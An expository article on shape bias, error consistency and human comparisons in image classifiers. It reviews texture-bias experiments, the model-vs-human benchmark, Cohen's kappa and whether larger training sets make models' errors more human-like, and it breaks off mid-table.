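# Shape Bias and Human Error Consistency in Vision Models as Training Data Grows

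## Shape bias, error consistency and the human data behind them

Shape bias and error consistency measure how closely a computer vision model resembles a person at recognising objects in pictures. Shape bias is how often a model or person classifies an object by its outline rather than its surface pattern when the two suggest different classes. Error consistency is the extent to which a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures. Researchers mostly apply both measures to image classifiers, which are neural networks that take in the pixels of a picture and return a label such as "cat" or "truck".

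The early results come from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. More recent models learn from hundreds of millions or billions of pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared people with 52 models trained on anything from one million to about a billion pictures. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most kinds of distorted picture, but models and people still tended to get different pictures wrong. This is slightly surprising, because a model that recognises objects as well as a person does might be expected to fail on the same difficult pictures. The mismatch matters particularly to neuroscientists, because many of them use these networks as working models of human object recognition.

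### The discovery of texture bias

Until about 2018 the usual account of convolutional networks, then the dominant kind of image classifier, went roughly like this. Early layers pick out edges, later layers combine the edges into parts such as wheels and windows, and the last layers recognise the car from the arrangement of its parts. Some scattered findings did not fit. Networks could still classify pictures after researchers had scrambled the overall shape, and they did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and drop the texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set the two accounts against each other. (The paper appeared at a conference in 2019, and later work usually cites it under that year.)

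They first removed texture by turning photographs of objects into black silhouettes and edge drawings. People recognised both far better than the networks did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a silhouette, whatever cue it normally uses, because its training set contains nothing like one. A fairer test needed images with roughly natural statistics that still force a choice between shape and texture.

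A cue-conflict image combines the shape of one object class with the texture of another, such as a cat's contours filled with elephant skin. The team made these images with style transfer, a technique that Leon Gatys and colleagues published in 2016. It runs an object picture and a texture picture through an already trained network. It keeps the network's pattern of activity for the object picture, which preserves where things are, but for the texture picture it keeps only statistics of how strongly different features occur together, without their positions. It then adjusts the pixels of a third image, step by step, until that image resembles the object picture in layout and the texture picture in feature statistics.

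The source images were 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday classes, and 48 textures, three per class. Five of the classes are animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant, bird), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane) and six are household objects (chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven, keyboard). Animal textures were mostly patches of skin or fur. Man-made objects such as bottles have no obvious texture, so the team often used photographs of many copies side by side. They kept a source image only if all four networks in the study classified it correctly, because a network can't classify an image by its texture if it can't recognize that texture.

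The team made five images for each pairing of the 16 shape classes with the 16 texture classes, for a total of 16 × 16 × 5 = 1,280. In 80 of these, the shape and texture come from the same class (a bicycle with bicycle texture, for example), so there is no conflict, and the team excluded them when calculating the bias. That leaves 1,200 images, which is why later papers give different totals. Geirhos and colleagues (2021) count 1,280 cue-conflict images, whereas Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) count 1,200 in *Low-pass filtering improves behavioral alignment of vision models*.

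Shape bias is then a simple proportion:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

A "shape answer" is the class that supplied the image's shape, and a "texture answer" is the class that supplied its texture. Shape bias is the fraction of these answers that are shape answers, with all other answers excluded. If a model gives 150 shape answers, 530 texture answers and 520 other answers on the 1,200 images, its shape bias is 150 ÷ 680, or about 22%.

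That invented case is close to the real result for ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network and standard baseline, which had a shape bias of 22.1%. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) lists 21.4% for what appears to be the same network, so "about 21%" and "about 22%" refer to one finding. The other three networks scored 17.2% (VGG-16), 31.2% (GoogLeNet) and 42.9% (AlexNet). Ten people who saw the same images scored 95.9%.

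The instructions do not seem to explain the human figure. The experimenters gave the ten people neutral instructions to click on the object they saw, and said there was no right or wrong answer. A second group of ten, told to ignore texture, answered almost exactly as the first had. A third group, told to ignore shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias. So people seem to use shape by default and find it hard to stop.

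The 95.9% figure excludes responses that matched neither cue, which made up roughly a fifth of people's responses. The ten people named the shape class on between 62% and 86% of all cue-conflict images, with an average of about 78%. Geirhos and colleagues noted in the texture study that many of the images were hard for both people and networks. They also created the conflict another way, using silhouettes as stencils to cut out textures. People again favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, so the size of that preference depends partly on how the images are made.

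The same study also looked for the cause and considered the role of training data. Some of its evidence came from BagNets, modified ResNet-50s that process only small patches of a picture and so cannot relate distant parts to each other. With patches of 9 × 9 pixels from a 224 × 224 picture, a BagNet still had the correct ImageNet label among its five best guesses 70.0% of the time, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50. Small patches of texture evidently provide much of the information needed to label ImageNet pictures, so a network may not learn shape if its training doesn't require it.

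The team created Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer predicted the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one behind the cue-conflict images, so that a network could not benefit from having seen the same technique in training. On these pictures the 9 × 9 BagNet's accuracy fell to 10.0%, while a ResNet-50 trained on them reached 79.0%. That ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original ImageNet. The texture bias therefore came from the training pictures. A larger ResNet trained on Open Images, another photograph collection, had a similar bias, so the problem was not limited to ImageNet.

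The network trained on stylized pictures also coped better than the ordinary one with every distortion in the study except blur, although none of the distortions had appeared in its training. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that human vision may be so robust because it relies on shape, since noise or bad weather destroys texture more easily than outline. If so, a model that comes to rely on shape should also handle distortion better, and it might start to make mistakes on the same pictures as people. Testing either idea requires a wide range of distorted pictures and people's answers to each one.

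### The model-vs-human benchmark

Geirhos and colleagues assembled the model-vs-human benchmark in 2021. It contains 17 sets of altered images with answers from 90 people. Five sets apply a single manipulation each. The other twelve each apply a distortion, most of them at several strengths, to show how accuracy falls as the distortion increases. The images, human answers and scoring code are public as a Python toolbox, *modelvshuman*.

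| Image sets | People per set | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 7 | 800 |
| Stylized pictures (texture replaced by the style of a painting) | 5 | 800 |
| Edge drawings; silhouettes | 10 | 160 |
| Cue-conflict images | 10 | 1,280 |
| Greyscale, low contrast, high-pass filtering, low-pass filtering, rotation, uniform noise, three "eidolon" distortions | 4 | 1,280 |
| Phase noise, power equalisation, false colour | 4 | 1,120 |

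Low-pass filtering blurs a picture by removing fine detail, while high-pass filtering keeps only the fine detail. Phase noise and power equalisation alter the wave patterns that add up to form a picture. Phase noise disturbs how the waves line up, and power equalisation evens out their strengths. The eidolon distortions jumble local structure, so the picture seems to dissolve.

The rows of the table add up to 90 people and 85,120 trials, which matches the published totals and implies that nobody took part in more than one set. Human performance on each of the twelve graded distortions is based on only four observers. Geirhos and colleagues chose to test a few people in a laboratory, each doing a great many trials, rather than a large online crowd, because a laboratory gives control over timing, screen calibration, viewing distance and attention. The data for edge drawings, silhouettes and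 cue-conflict images come from the earlier texture study. In the new experiments that the team ran for the benchmark, every participant took an eyesight test, completed 320 practice trials and could earn a bonus for accuracy.

The most important feature of the human data for comparing errors is that everyone in a set saw exactly the same images. Human data for the twelve graded distortions had been collected in 2018, but different people had seen different images, so the data could show how often people fail but not whether two people fail on the same image. The team therefore ran those twelve experiments again.

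A trial went as follows. The participant sat in a darkened room 107 cm from the screen and saw a small square to fix the eyes on. The picture then appeared for 200 milliseconds, at a size of 3 degrees of visual angle (under 6 cm across at that distance). A patch of noise replaced it at once. Finally a grid of 16 icons came up, one for each of the 16 classes, and the participant clicked on one, guessing if unsure. In the texture study, which used the same procedure, the noise lasted 200 ms and the response screen 1,500 ms. (The main text of that study gives the exposure as 300 ms and the appendix as 200 ms. Only the second figure fits the stated total of 2,200 ms per trial.)

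The pictures are shown only briefly because most of the models are feedforward, meaning the signal passes through the layers once, from pixels to label. The human visual system also has recurrent connections, through which later stages feed back to earlier ones and can refine a first impression. A brief exposure limits this feedback, and the noise patch, which psychologists call a backward mask, disrupts processing that would otherwise continue after the picture disappears. The experiment therefore measures what people can recognise at a single glance, which is the fairest human counterpart to one pass through a network.

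The benchmark underestimates what people can do because they see each image only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that people would probably score higher with more time. But Wolff and colleagues point out that with longer exposures people would make fewer mistakes, and a larger share of those would come from lapses of attention and slips of the hand, which makes error patterns erratic. Beyond about 200 ms, people also start to move their eyes around the picture, and the task begins to depend more on reasoning and less on perception.

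Human participants choose among 16 categories, but an ImageNet classifier assigns probabilities to 1,000 classes, so its output must be converted to the same 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, to map 227 of those classes to the 16 categories. A category's score is the average probability of its classes, and the category with the highest score is the model's answer.

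Averaging the fine-class probabilities within a category, instead of adding them, avoids favouring categories that contain many ImageNet classes. If all 1,000 classes were equally common in training, the probability of a fine class is proportional to how well that class accounts for the picture. The 16 categories are equally common in the experiment, so each should start with a prior probability of 1/16, however many fine classes it contains. Under that prior, and with the fine classes inside a category equally likely, the category's probability is proportional to the average probability of its fine classes. If 100 dog breeds share a total probability of 0.5 for a picture and two kinds of clock share 0.1, the dog average is 0.005 and the clock average is 0.05. The answer is therefore "clock", whereas adding the probabilities would give "dog".

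The team could instead have retrained the last layer of each network on the 16 categories. They decided against it because retraining involves many choices that could skew the results, and because the last layer of some small networks holds more than half of all the parameters. Models that match pictures to text do not need the mapping. Wolff and colleagues, for instance, tested such models directly on the names of the 16 categories.

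### From accuracy to error consistency

The most familiar score on the benchmark is out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the share of correct answers on images altered in ways assumed to be absent from the training images. That assumption is reasonable for ImageNet but less certain for pictures collected from the web. Each of the 17 sets counts equally toward the score. The scoring leaves out the easiest level of each graded distortion, which is often the unaltered picture. It also leaves out any level at which people average below 20% correct, because comparing error patterns is not very informative when people are mostly guessing. In the contrast set, for example, these rules exclude full contrast and the 3% and 1% levels.

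Accuracy does not show which images an observer, human or model, gets wrong. Two observers who are each right on 70% of the images may fail on the same 30% or share no failures at all. Their agreement can be measured as the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, which the benchmark calls observed consistency.

Observed consistency is nearly useless when both observers are highly accurate. If two observers each have 95% accuracy and never make an error on the same image, they still agree on 90% of the images because each gets most of them right. That 90% could easily be mistaken for strong evidence of similarity.

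The remedy is to ask how much agreement chance alone would produce. If two observers with accuracies p₁ and p₂ were unrelated, they would both be right on a share p₁ × p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). The sum of these is the expected agreement. Error consistency is the part of the observed agreement that goes beyond it, relative to the most that could have gone beyond it:

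kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Statisticians call this Cohen's kappa, after Jacob Cohen, who introduced it in 1960. Social scientists and doctors had long used it to check whether two people rate the same cases alike when Geirhos and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to compare the errors of people and networks. A kappa of 0 means that two observers agree as often as chance predicts, a negative value means that they agree less often than that, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images.

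Suppose one observer is right on 90 of 100 images and the other on 70. By chance, they would both be right on 63 and both wrong on 3, so the expected agreement is 0.66. If they actually agree on 76 images, kappa is (0.76 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.10 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.29. They are then both right on 68 images and both wrong on 8, so the second observer missed eight of the ten images that the first missed, compared with three expected by chance. Kappa is only 0.29 despite this overlap partly because it cannot reach 1 when observers have different accuracies.

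| Accuracies | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.905 | −0.05 |
| 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The last two rows have the same raw agreement. It is slightly below the level expected by chance for the accurate pair, but for the weaker pair it is strong evidence that both misclassify the same images.

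Kappa depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong. If a person calls a blurred cat a dog and a model calls it a truck, the two count as agreeing because both are wrong. The name "error consistency" is slightly imprecise, since the calculation also counts shared successes. Geirhos and colleagues defend the name by arguing that people and networks are right most of the time, so the few errors carry most of the information.

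They also note that two observers who use the same strategy should find the same images hard, so a kappa near zero is evidence that their strategies differ. A high kappa does not prove that the strategies are the same, because two observers could make identical errors while using different strategies, just as two sorting programs can use different algorithms and return identical lists. High error consistency is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim of human-like vision.

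The benchmark scores a model by computing kappa between the model and each person at each level of distortion, then averaging over people, then levels, then the 17 sets. Applying the same procedure to each person, compared with the other people who saw the same images, gives the human-to-human error consistency, which is the natural yardstick for models.

### What people score

Wolff and colleagues report human averages of 0.96 for shape bias, 0.72 for OOD accuracy and 0.43 for error consistency. The accuracy is low because the images are degraded and people see them only briefly. People get nearly everything right on ordinary photographs.

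The human-to-human figure of 0.43 is far below 1, so even people who look at the same images under the same conditions share only some of their errors. Some of the shortfall is presumably due to guessing, because participants had to pick a category even when they had no idea, and two people who guess will often guess right on different images. Whatever the cause, a model's error consistency with people is better compared with 0.43 than with 1.

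Agreement between people also varies with the kind of image. On cue-conflict images, people agree with each other at a kappa of 0.331, while ResNet-50 agrees with people at 0.068, barely above chance. Geirhos and colleagues also tested networks that had trained on stylized pictures to different degrees. As shape bias rose from 21.4% to 81.4%, error consistency with people rose from 0.068 to 0.195. This is thin evidence, from only four networks and one kind of image, but it fits the expectation that networks that rely more on shape make more human-like errors. However, the network with the highest shape bias, which had most of the human shape bias, closed only about half the gap between ResNet-50's consistency with people and people's consistency with each other.

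## The case that more training data makes machine vision more human-like

A ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures relies mostly on shape, but only because researchers repainted every picture in its training set. Larger collections of ordinary pictures seem to push models the same way without this step. The argument is that ImageNet is small and uniform enough for a model to identify most of its objects from patches of texture. In hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, the same object appears in drawings, adverts and bad photographs, with many different surfaces, so texture becomes a less reliable guide and shape a better one. A model trained on these pictures should therefore rely more on shape, cope better with distortion and perhaps make more human-like mistakes.

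Most of the evidence comes from two studies that used the model-vs-human benchmark. Geirhos and colleagues published a comparison of 52 models in 2021, and *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) tested a much larger model from Google.

### The 2021 comparison

The 2021 study classes 40 of its 52 models as trained on ImageNet alone, and 24 of those are standard convolutional networks. The other twelve learned from more pictures:

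- Six ResNets called BiT-M ("Big Transfer") and two vision transformers used 14 million pictures. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts a picture into square patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch.
- Noisy Student used 300 million pictures. Another network supplied labels for the extra pictures, so those labels are guesses.
- CLIP, from OpenAI, used 400 million pictures from the web. It learns to match each picture with the text that came with it.
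- Two networks called SWSL ("semi-weakly supervised") used 940 million pictures.

More training data had the biggest effect on out-of-distribution accuracy of anything Geirhos and colleagues examined. The standard ResNet-50 scored 0.56, the larger SWSL network (a ResNeXt-101) 0.70, CLIP 0.71 and Noisy Student 0.83. People average 0.72, so CLIP and SWSL nearly match them and Noisy Student is well ahead. On a few of the image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, the models trained on more data also made mistakes that were more like people's.

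Shape bias also rose. In 2021 several kinds of model had a higher shape bias than ordinary convolutional networks, but none matched people. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) lists exact figures for some of these models and for Google's ViT-22B.

| Observer | Training images | Shape bias | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 21% | 0.56 |
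| ViT-L | 14 million | 42% | 0.73 |
| CLIP (80 prompts) | 400 million | 57% | 0.71 |
| ViT-22B, fine-tuned at 384 pixels | 4 billion | 87% | 0.80 |
| People | – | 96% | 0.72 |

This is the case for scale at its strongest. Shape bias climbs with every step up in data, from a fifth to nearly nine tenths, and accuracy passes the human level. But the four models differ in much more than their data, and the CLIP row shows how much other choices can matter. To classify a picture with CLIP, researchers write a sentence for each class (a "prompt") and pick the class whose sentence fits the picture best. With 80 differently worded prompts per class, CLIP has a shape bias of 57%. With a single prompt, "a bad photo of a" followed by the class name, its shape bias is 80% and its OOD accuracy drops from 0.71 to 0.55. The wording of the prompts therefore moved CLIP's shape bias by 23 percentage points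 with no change in training data. (Jaini and colleagues describe their CLIP as the large version in the text and as a smaller one in the tables, so it is unclear which size these figures belong to.)

### The two regressions

To try to separate the influences, Geirhos and colleagues fitted two linear regressions to the 52 models, one for OOD accuracy and one for error consistency with people. Such a regression estimates how much a score changes with one property while the others stay fixed. Each candidate property had two options: ImageNet or more than ImageNet, convolutional network or transformer, and supervised or self-supervised training (learning from pictures with or without labels). The team began with one property and added another only if it explained significantly more of the variation.

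Dataset size was the most significant predictor of both accuracy and error consistency. Its p-value was about 5 in a billion for accuracy and about 3 in 100,000 for error consistency. The p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if dataset size made no difference. Being a transformer had no significant effect of its own on accuracy (p = 0.86) and a modest one on error consistency (p = 0.02). The training objective had no significant effect of its own on error consistency (p = 0.10).

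However, a small p-value does not mean a large effect. In the published scores, the twelve models with more data average 0.70 on OOD accuracy and the other 40 average 0.55, a difference that covers most of the distance to the human average of 0.72. For error consistency, the averages are 0.23 and 0.19, compared with 0.43 between people, so the models with more data have closed only about 15% of the gap.

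The regressions also have some serious limits:

- The split is coarse. A model with 14 million pictures counts the same as one with 940 million, so the regressions can't show whether performance keeps improving after the first step beyond ImageNet.
- They contain no term for the size of the model, for image augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping or blurring) or for the quality of the labels. If models with more data also tend to be larger, the regressions give the data credit for the size.
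- The 52 models are not independent draws from some population of models. Half of the twelve large-data models are variants of BiT-M, so one training recipe carries a lot of weight.

The evidence for the interactions is even weaker. In the error-consistency regression, the effect of dataset size depended on the training objective (p = 0.006). But all eight self-supervised models were trained only on ImageNet, so this result must rest on whichever large-data models the team did not count as supervised, quite possibly CLIP alone. In the accuracy regression, the effect of dataset size depended on architecture (p = 0.02), but only six of the 52 models, including CLIP, were transformers.

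The regressions explain 50% of the variation in error consistency and 58% of the variation in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues noted that the accuracy model fitted less well because its residuals were not quite normally distributed. The regressions seem to be good evidence that models with more data do better, but weak evidence that data is the reason.

### Comparisons that come closer to isolating data

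A better test keeps the architecture fixed and changes the data. One comparison in the 2021 study comes close, using a ResNet-50 trained at three data scales.

| Version of ResNet-50 | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.3 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 0.654 | 0.240 |
| SWSL | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |

Accuracy rises with each increase in training data, which supports the data view. But the first increase, elevenfold, adds 0.095, while the next, 67-fold, adds only 0.023. Error consistency rises and then falls almost to where it started. So if data alone explains these differences, most of its benefit comes from the first increase.

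Even this comparison varies more than the amount of data. BiT-M uses a revised version of the ResNet design, and the three networks had different kinds of labels and different training recipes. Some of the 0.095 may come from these differences, and poorer labels may have held back the SWSL network. Training one network on random subsets of a single large collection, with everything else fixed, would isolate the effect of the amount of data much better.

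#### Model size

Larger networks do better on the distorted images even without extra training data. Among standard ResNets trained on ImageNet, accuracy rises from 0.521 with 18 layers to 0.584 with 152. Among the six BiT-M networks, all trained on 14 million images, it ranges from 0.654 for the smallest network to a high of 0.694. These gains are smaller than the 0.095 difference between the first two ResNet-50s, so network size probably does not explain all of the improvement seen with more data.

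Error consistency does not clearly improve with model size. The 18-layer ResNet scores 0.201 and the 152-layer one 0.190, and the BiT-M scores range from 0.204 to 0.252 with no clear trend by size. Increasing the training set from 1.3 million to 14 million pictures raised ResNet-50's agreement with people, but making ResNets deeper did not, which supports the data view.

#### Augmentation

SimCLR is a self-supervised method that trains on ImageNet with random crops, colour changes and blur. Its widest network, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, reached an accuracy of 0.677, matching the SWSL ResNet-50, which was trained on about 700 times as many images. The normal-width SimCLR network scored 0.596, so much of the gain came from width. The rest seems to come from augmentation rather than self-supervision, since supervised networks with the same augmentation handled distorted images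 just as well.

Better augmentation and a wider network can therefore raise OOD accuracy as much as hundreds of millions of extra images. But they did not make the networks' errors more human-like. All three SimCLR networks have an error consistency of about 0.18, lower than the standard ResNet-50's.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues tested five ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet with different amounts of it. Shape bias rose with each increase in adversarial training, and these networks ended up more shape-biased than nearly every other model in the study. Error consistency also rose, from 0.178 to 0.240, the same value as for the BiT-M ResNet-50, which was trained on 14 million pictures. Accuracy fell from 0.545 without adversarial training to 0.501 with the most, and turning a picture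 by 90 degrees cut accuracy by half.

This weakens the argument from shape bias. Experiments with stylized pictures had already shown that a model can have a high shape bias without a large dataset. A high shape bias also doesn't always make a model more robust. When a model trained on billions of pictures has a high shape bias, the amount of data is only one possible reason.

#### What the pictures contain

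Geirhos and colleagues argued that the training set should matter more than the architecture because any sufficiently flexible network will find the shortcuts in its dataset. Shortcuts are cues that predict the label in that dataset but not in general. If they are right, two networks with different architectures trained on the same pictures should make more similar mistakes than two networks with the same architecture trained on different pictures.

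A ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, an older and quite different architecture, were both trained on ImageNet. On edge drawings, they had an error consistency of 0.68 with each other, while the same ResNet-50 had an error consistency of only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on stylized pictures. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 was more consistent with the VGG-16 than with the other ResNet-50 on all five image sets tested, although the difference on silhouettes was small (0.71 against 0.67).

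This is strong evidence that training data shapes a model's errors. However, Stylized-ImageNet has the same number of pictures as ImageNet, only repainted, so the experiment tests the effect of the pictures' content rather than their number. A larger collection could help mainly because it is more varied. In that case, a small, varied set might work nearly as well, and adding another billion similar photographs might help very little.

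### Attempts to explain CLIP

CLIP was the most human-like model of 2021. Its accuracy was close to that of people, and its error consistency of 0.281 was the highest of the 52 models. It differs from a standard ResNet-50 in almost every respect. It was trained on 400 million pictures, with text instead of class labels and a different loss function (the quantity that training minimises), and it uses a transformer instead of a convolutional network. Geirhos and colleagues tested several possible reasons why CLIP was so human-like.

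Training on a few hundred million pictures does not guarantee human-like errors. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million, has the highest accuracy of the 52 models, but its error consistency is 0.169, lower than that of the standard ResNet-50. Comparing it with CLIP is not entirely fair, because Noisy Student was trained largely on labels predicted by another network, while CLIP was trained with text from the web for every picture.

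Next they tested whether CLIP might do well simply because it never learned from ImageNet's labels, about 6% of which are wrong by one estimate. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet pictures and trained two ResNet-50s from scratch on the new labels. One learned from only the class CLIP rated most probable for each picture, and the other from the probabilities CLIP assigned to all the classes. The second network reproduced those probabilities almost perfectly, but neither network improved much on the ordinary ResNet-50 on any of the benchmark's measures.

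That result makes it unlikely that ImageNet's label errors are the cause. It also roughly fits the data view, since the networks' behaviour stayed the same when the images did. But it doesn't test every aspect of CLIP's supervision. The new networks learned from CLIP's outputs for 1,000 fixed classes, whereas CLIP learned from free text, which can mention colours, backgrounds, actions and styles. Richer descriptions might still matter when paired with more varied images.

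The last candidate was the loss function. OpenAI had also released a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 in place of the transformer, and this version did surprisingly badly on nearly all of the distorted images, except those with high-pass filtering. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CLIP's loss works well only with the right architecture.

The ResNet-50 version's poor results are also a problem for the view that more data makes machine vision more human-like. OpenAI trained its CLIP models on the same 400 million pictures, so this network had about 300 times as many as a standard ResNet-50, yet it gained little robustness from them. The SWSL ResNet-50 shows that a network of this type can benefit from a huge dataset under a different training method. Extra data seems to help only when the architecture and training method can make use of it, and the 2021 experiments do not establish which combinations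 work.

### ViT-22B

ViT-22B extends the comparison to about 4 billion pictures. It is a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns. Dehghani and colleagues trained it on an enlarged version of JFT, a Google collection with semi-automatic labels from a hierarchy of 30,000 classes. They trained on the full collection about three times, at 224 × 224 pixels.

The team then fine-tuned three copies on ImageNet, which means that they continued the training for a while on the smaller dataset, at 224, 384 and 560 pixels. They report that ViT-22B had the highest shape bias anyone had recorded in a vision model, and give 87% for the 384-pixel version. They also report that it set a new record on every measure in the benchmark. That is true of the family, but no single version holds all the records. Jaini and colleagues list the scores:

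| Fine-tuning resolution | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 0.837 | 0.197 |
| 384 pixels | 0.798 | 0.258 |
| 560 pixels | 0.639 | 0.281 |

All three versions have the same architecture and were trained on the same 4 billion pictures, yet their accuracy varies by almost 0.20. That is more than the difference between a ResNet-50 trained on 1.3 million pictures and one trained on 940 million. Across the three versions, errors also become less human-like as accuracy rises. The 224-pixel version is the most accurate model in Jaini and colleagues' table of 58, but its errors match people's slightly less well than the standard ResNet-50's do. The 560-pixel version has the most human-like errors of the three, level with CLIP's, and is less accurate than people.

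A single number for ViT-22B therefore provides little evidence about the effect of data. The 224-pixel version could support the claim that scale produces superhuman robustness, and the 560-pixel version could support the claim that it produces human-like errors, but no version supports both. The 384-pixel version is the best compromise, and it also comes closest to human accuracy across the different kinds and strengths of distortion.

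It is unclear why resolution matters so much. The benchmark's pictures are 224 pixels wide, so the higher-resolution versions of the model presumably receive enlarged copies with no additional detail. ViT-22B always cuts its input into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 256 patches at 224 pixels and 1,600 at 560 pixels, so each patch covers a much smaller piece of the object at the higher resolution. Fine-tuning at a new resolution may therefore change which details the model uses, even though it has learned from the same pictures.

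#### Separating ViT-22B's data from its size

ViT-22B is also far larger than any model in the 2021 study, and Dehghani and colleagues tested only the three ViT-22B versions on the human benchmark. Testing a smaller model trained on the same pictures would have helped show whether the 87% shape bias comes from the training data or the model's size.

The paper compares ViT-22B on other tests with ViT-e, a model with about 4 billion parameters trained on the same data. One of these tests is ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. Before any fine-tuning, ViT-e classified 64.4% of them correctly and ViT-22B 66.9%. Increasing model size therefore adds some robustness when the data stays fixed, at least on this test. It probably also helps on the distorted images, but how much is unknown.

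ViT-22B also did badly on tests of perceptual similarity, which measure whether a model's internal features reflect how alike two image patches look to people. Adapted to pictures of 64 × 64 pixels, it scored 64.9, well below all the earlier models in the comparison and not far above the 62.3 of an untrained copy. Yet its accuracy on ImageNet pictures of that size was 84.2%, which Dehghani and colleagues put at 16% better than the best models trained only on ImageNet. Earlier work had found that very accurate classifiers tend to match human judgments of similarity less well, and training on 4 billion pictures did not remove this trade-off. More data may have made the model's labels more human-like, but it evidently did not do so for every aspect of its vision.

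### Newer large models

If data scale drives shape bias, later models trained on billions of pictures should also rank high. The few results so far are mixed. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of OpenCLIP and three DINOv2 models. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, was trained on 2 billion pictures with text, while Meta trained the DINOv2 models on 142 million pictures without labels. The researchers froze each model, trained a simple classifier on top of it with ImageNet's labels, and tested whether its preference for shape over texture differed significantly from an even split.

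On the standard cue-conflict images, two of the three OpenCLIP models showed no significant preference for shape (p = 0.28 and 0.57), and the third was borderline (p = 0.04). All three DINOv2 models showed a significant preference, with about a fourteenth of the training data. The p-values don't measure how large each preference was, but they don't fit well with a simple rule that more images mean more shape bias. They fit better with CLIP's score of 57% with 80 prompts, which is not far above an even split.

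Kim and colleagues instead attribute OpenCLIP's lack of a shape preference to a flaw in the cue-conflict images. They had expected it to favour shape because earlier work suggested that models trained on pictures and text do. They built a replacement set of 6,000 images in which shape and texture are easier to recognise, and all six models preferred shape on it (p = 0.002 or lower). This result supports the data view only if one accepts the new images as the better test. It also leaves the comparison between 142 million and 2 billion pictures unresolved, because both model families preferred shape.

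There is even less evidence for the most recent models. A brief search found no shape-bias scores for three large image models from 2025 (Meta's DINOv3 and Perception Encoder, and Google's SigLIP 2) or for the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026, which handle both pictures and text. ViT-22B's shape bias of 87%, from 2023, is still the main published figure for a classifier trained on billions of pictures.

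## The case that large models still fail on different images from people

As training sets have grown, models have become more accurate on distorted images and usually more biased towards shape, but their mistakes have become only slightly more like people's. Researchers had no good way to measure this similarity until 2020, when Geirhos and colleagues introduced error consistency and used it to compare people with 16 standard convolutional networks. The networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from AlexNet (2012) to much deeper ResNets and DenseNets.

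### Networks agree with one another

The 2020 study used the cue-conflict images, edge drawings and silhouettes from the earlier texture study, each with answers from ten people. People averaged 78% on the cue-conflict images (where the shape class counts as the right answer), 87% on the edge drawings and 75% on the silhouettes. The individual scores of the 16 networks average about 18%, 23% and 45%. (The text of the study gives 54% for the networks on silhouettes, but that is the score of ResNet-50 alone.)

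On all three sets, the networks agreed with one another more than people did. The highest error consistency between any two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ considerably in design and depth (121 and 18 layers). Networks from the same family agreed somewhat more on average, but agreement was high between families too. Taking a vote among several of these networks therefore helps less than one might hope, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

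Agreement with people was close to zero on the cue-conflict images and edge drawings, and it was no higher for networks that did better on ImageNet. On the cue-conflict images, AlexNet had an error consistency with people of 0.080, compared with 0.068 for ResNet-50. On silhouettes, however, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made more human-like errors, and accuracy explained about a quarter of the variation. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, better networks agreed less with people, but only two people had classified those photographs.

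Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a brain-inspired recurrent network with feedback connections that standard networks lack. It scored very well on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models partly by how well their internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in primates. Its developers called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. But its error consistency with people on cue-conflict images was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, while its consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.711. Its highest consistency with any one person was below the lowest consistency between two people. So a model can have feedback connections and predict neural activity well, yet still make many of the same mistakes as a standard network.

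The team concluded that people and these networks very likely use different strategies. I think that is probably right, but the near-zero kappa values make the evidence look stronger than it is, since kappa can't be high when one observer is right about four times as often as the other. The study also couldn't show whether more data would help, because every network had the same training set.

### Shape bias has moved much further than error consistency

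Later results for models trained on more data make the comparison possible. In the table below, the scores for ResNet-50, ViT-L and ViT-22B come from Jaini and colleagues, and the scores for people and OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 come from Wolff and colleagues.

| Observer | Training images | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
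| ViT-L | 14 million | 42% | 0.73 | 0.21 |
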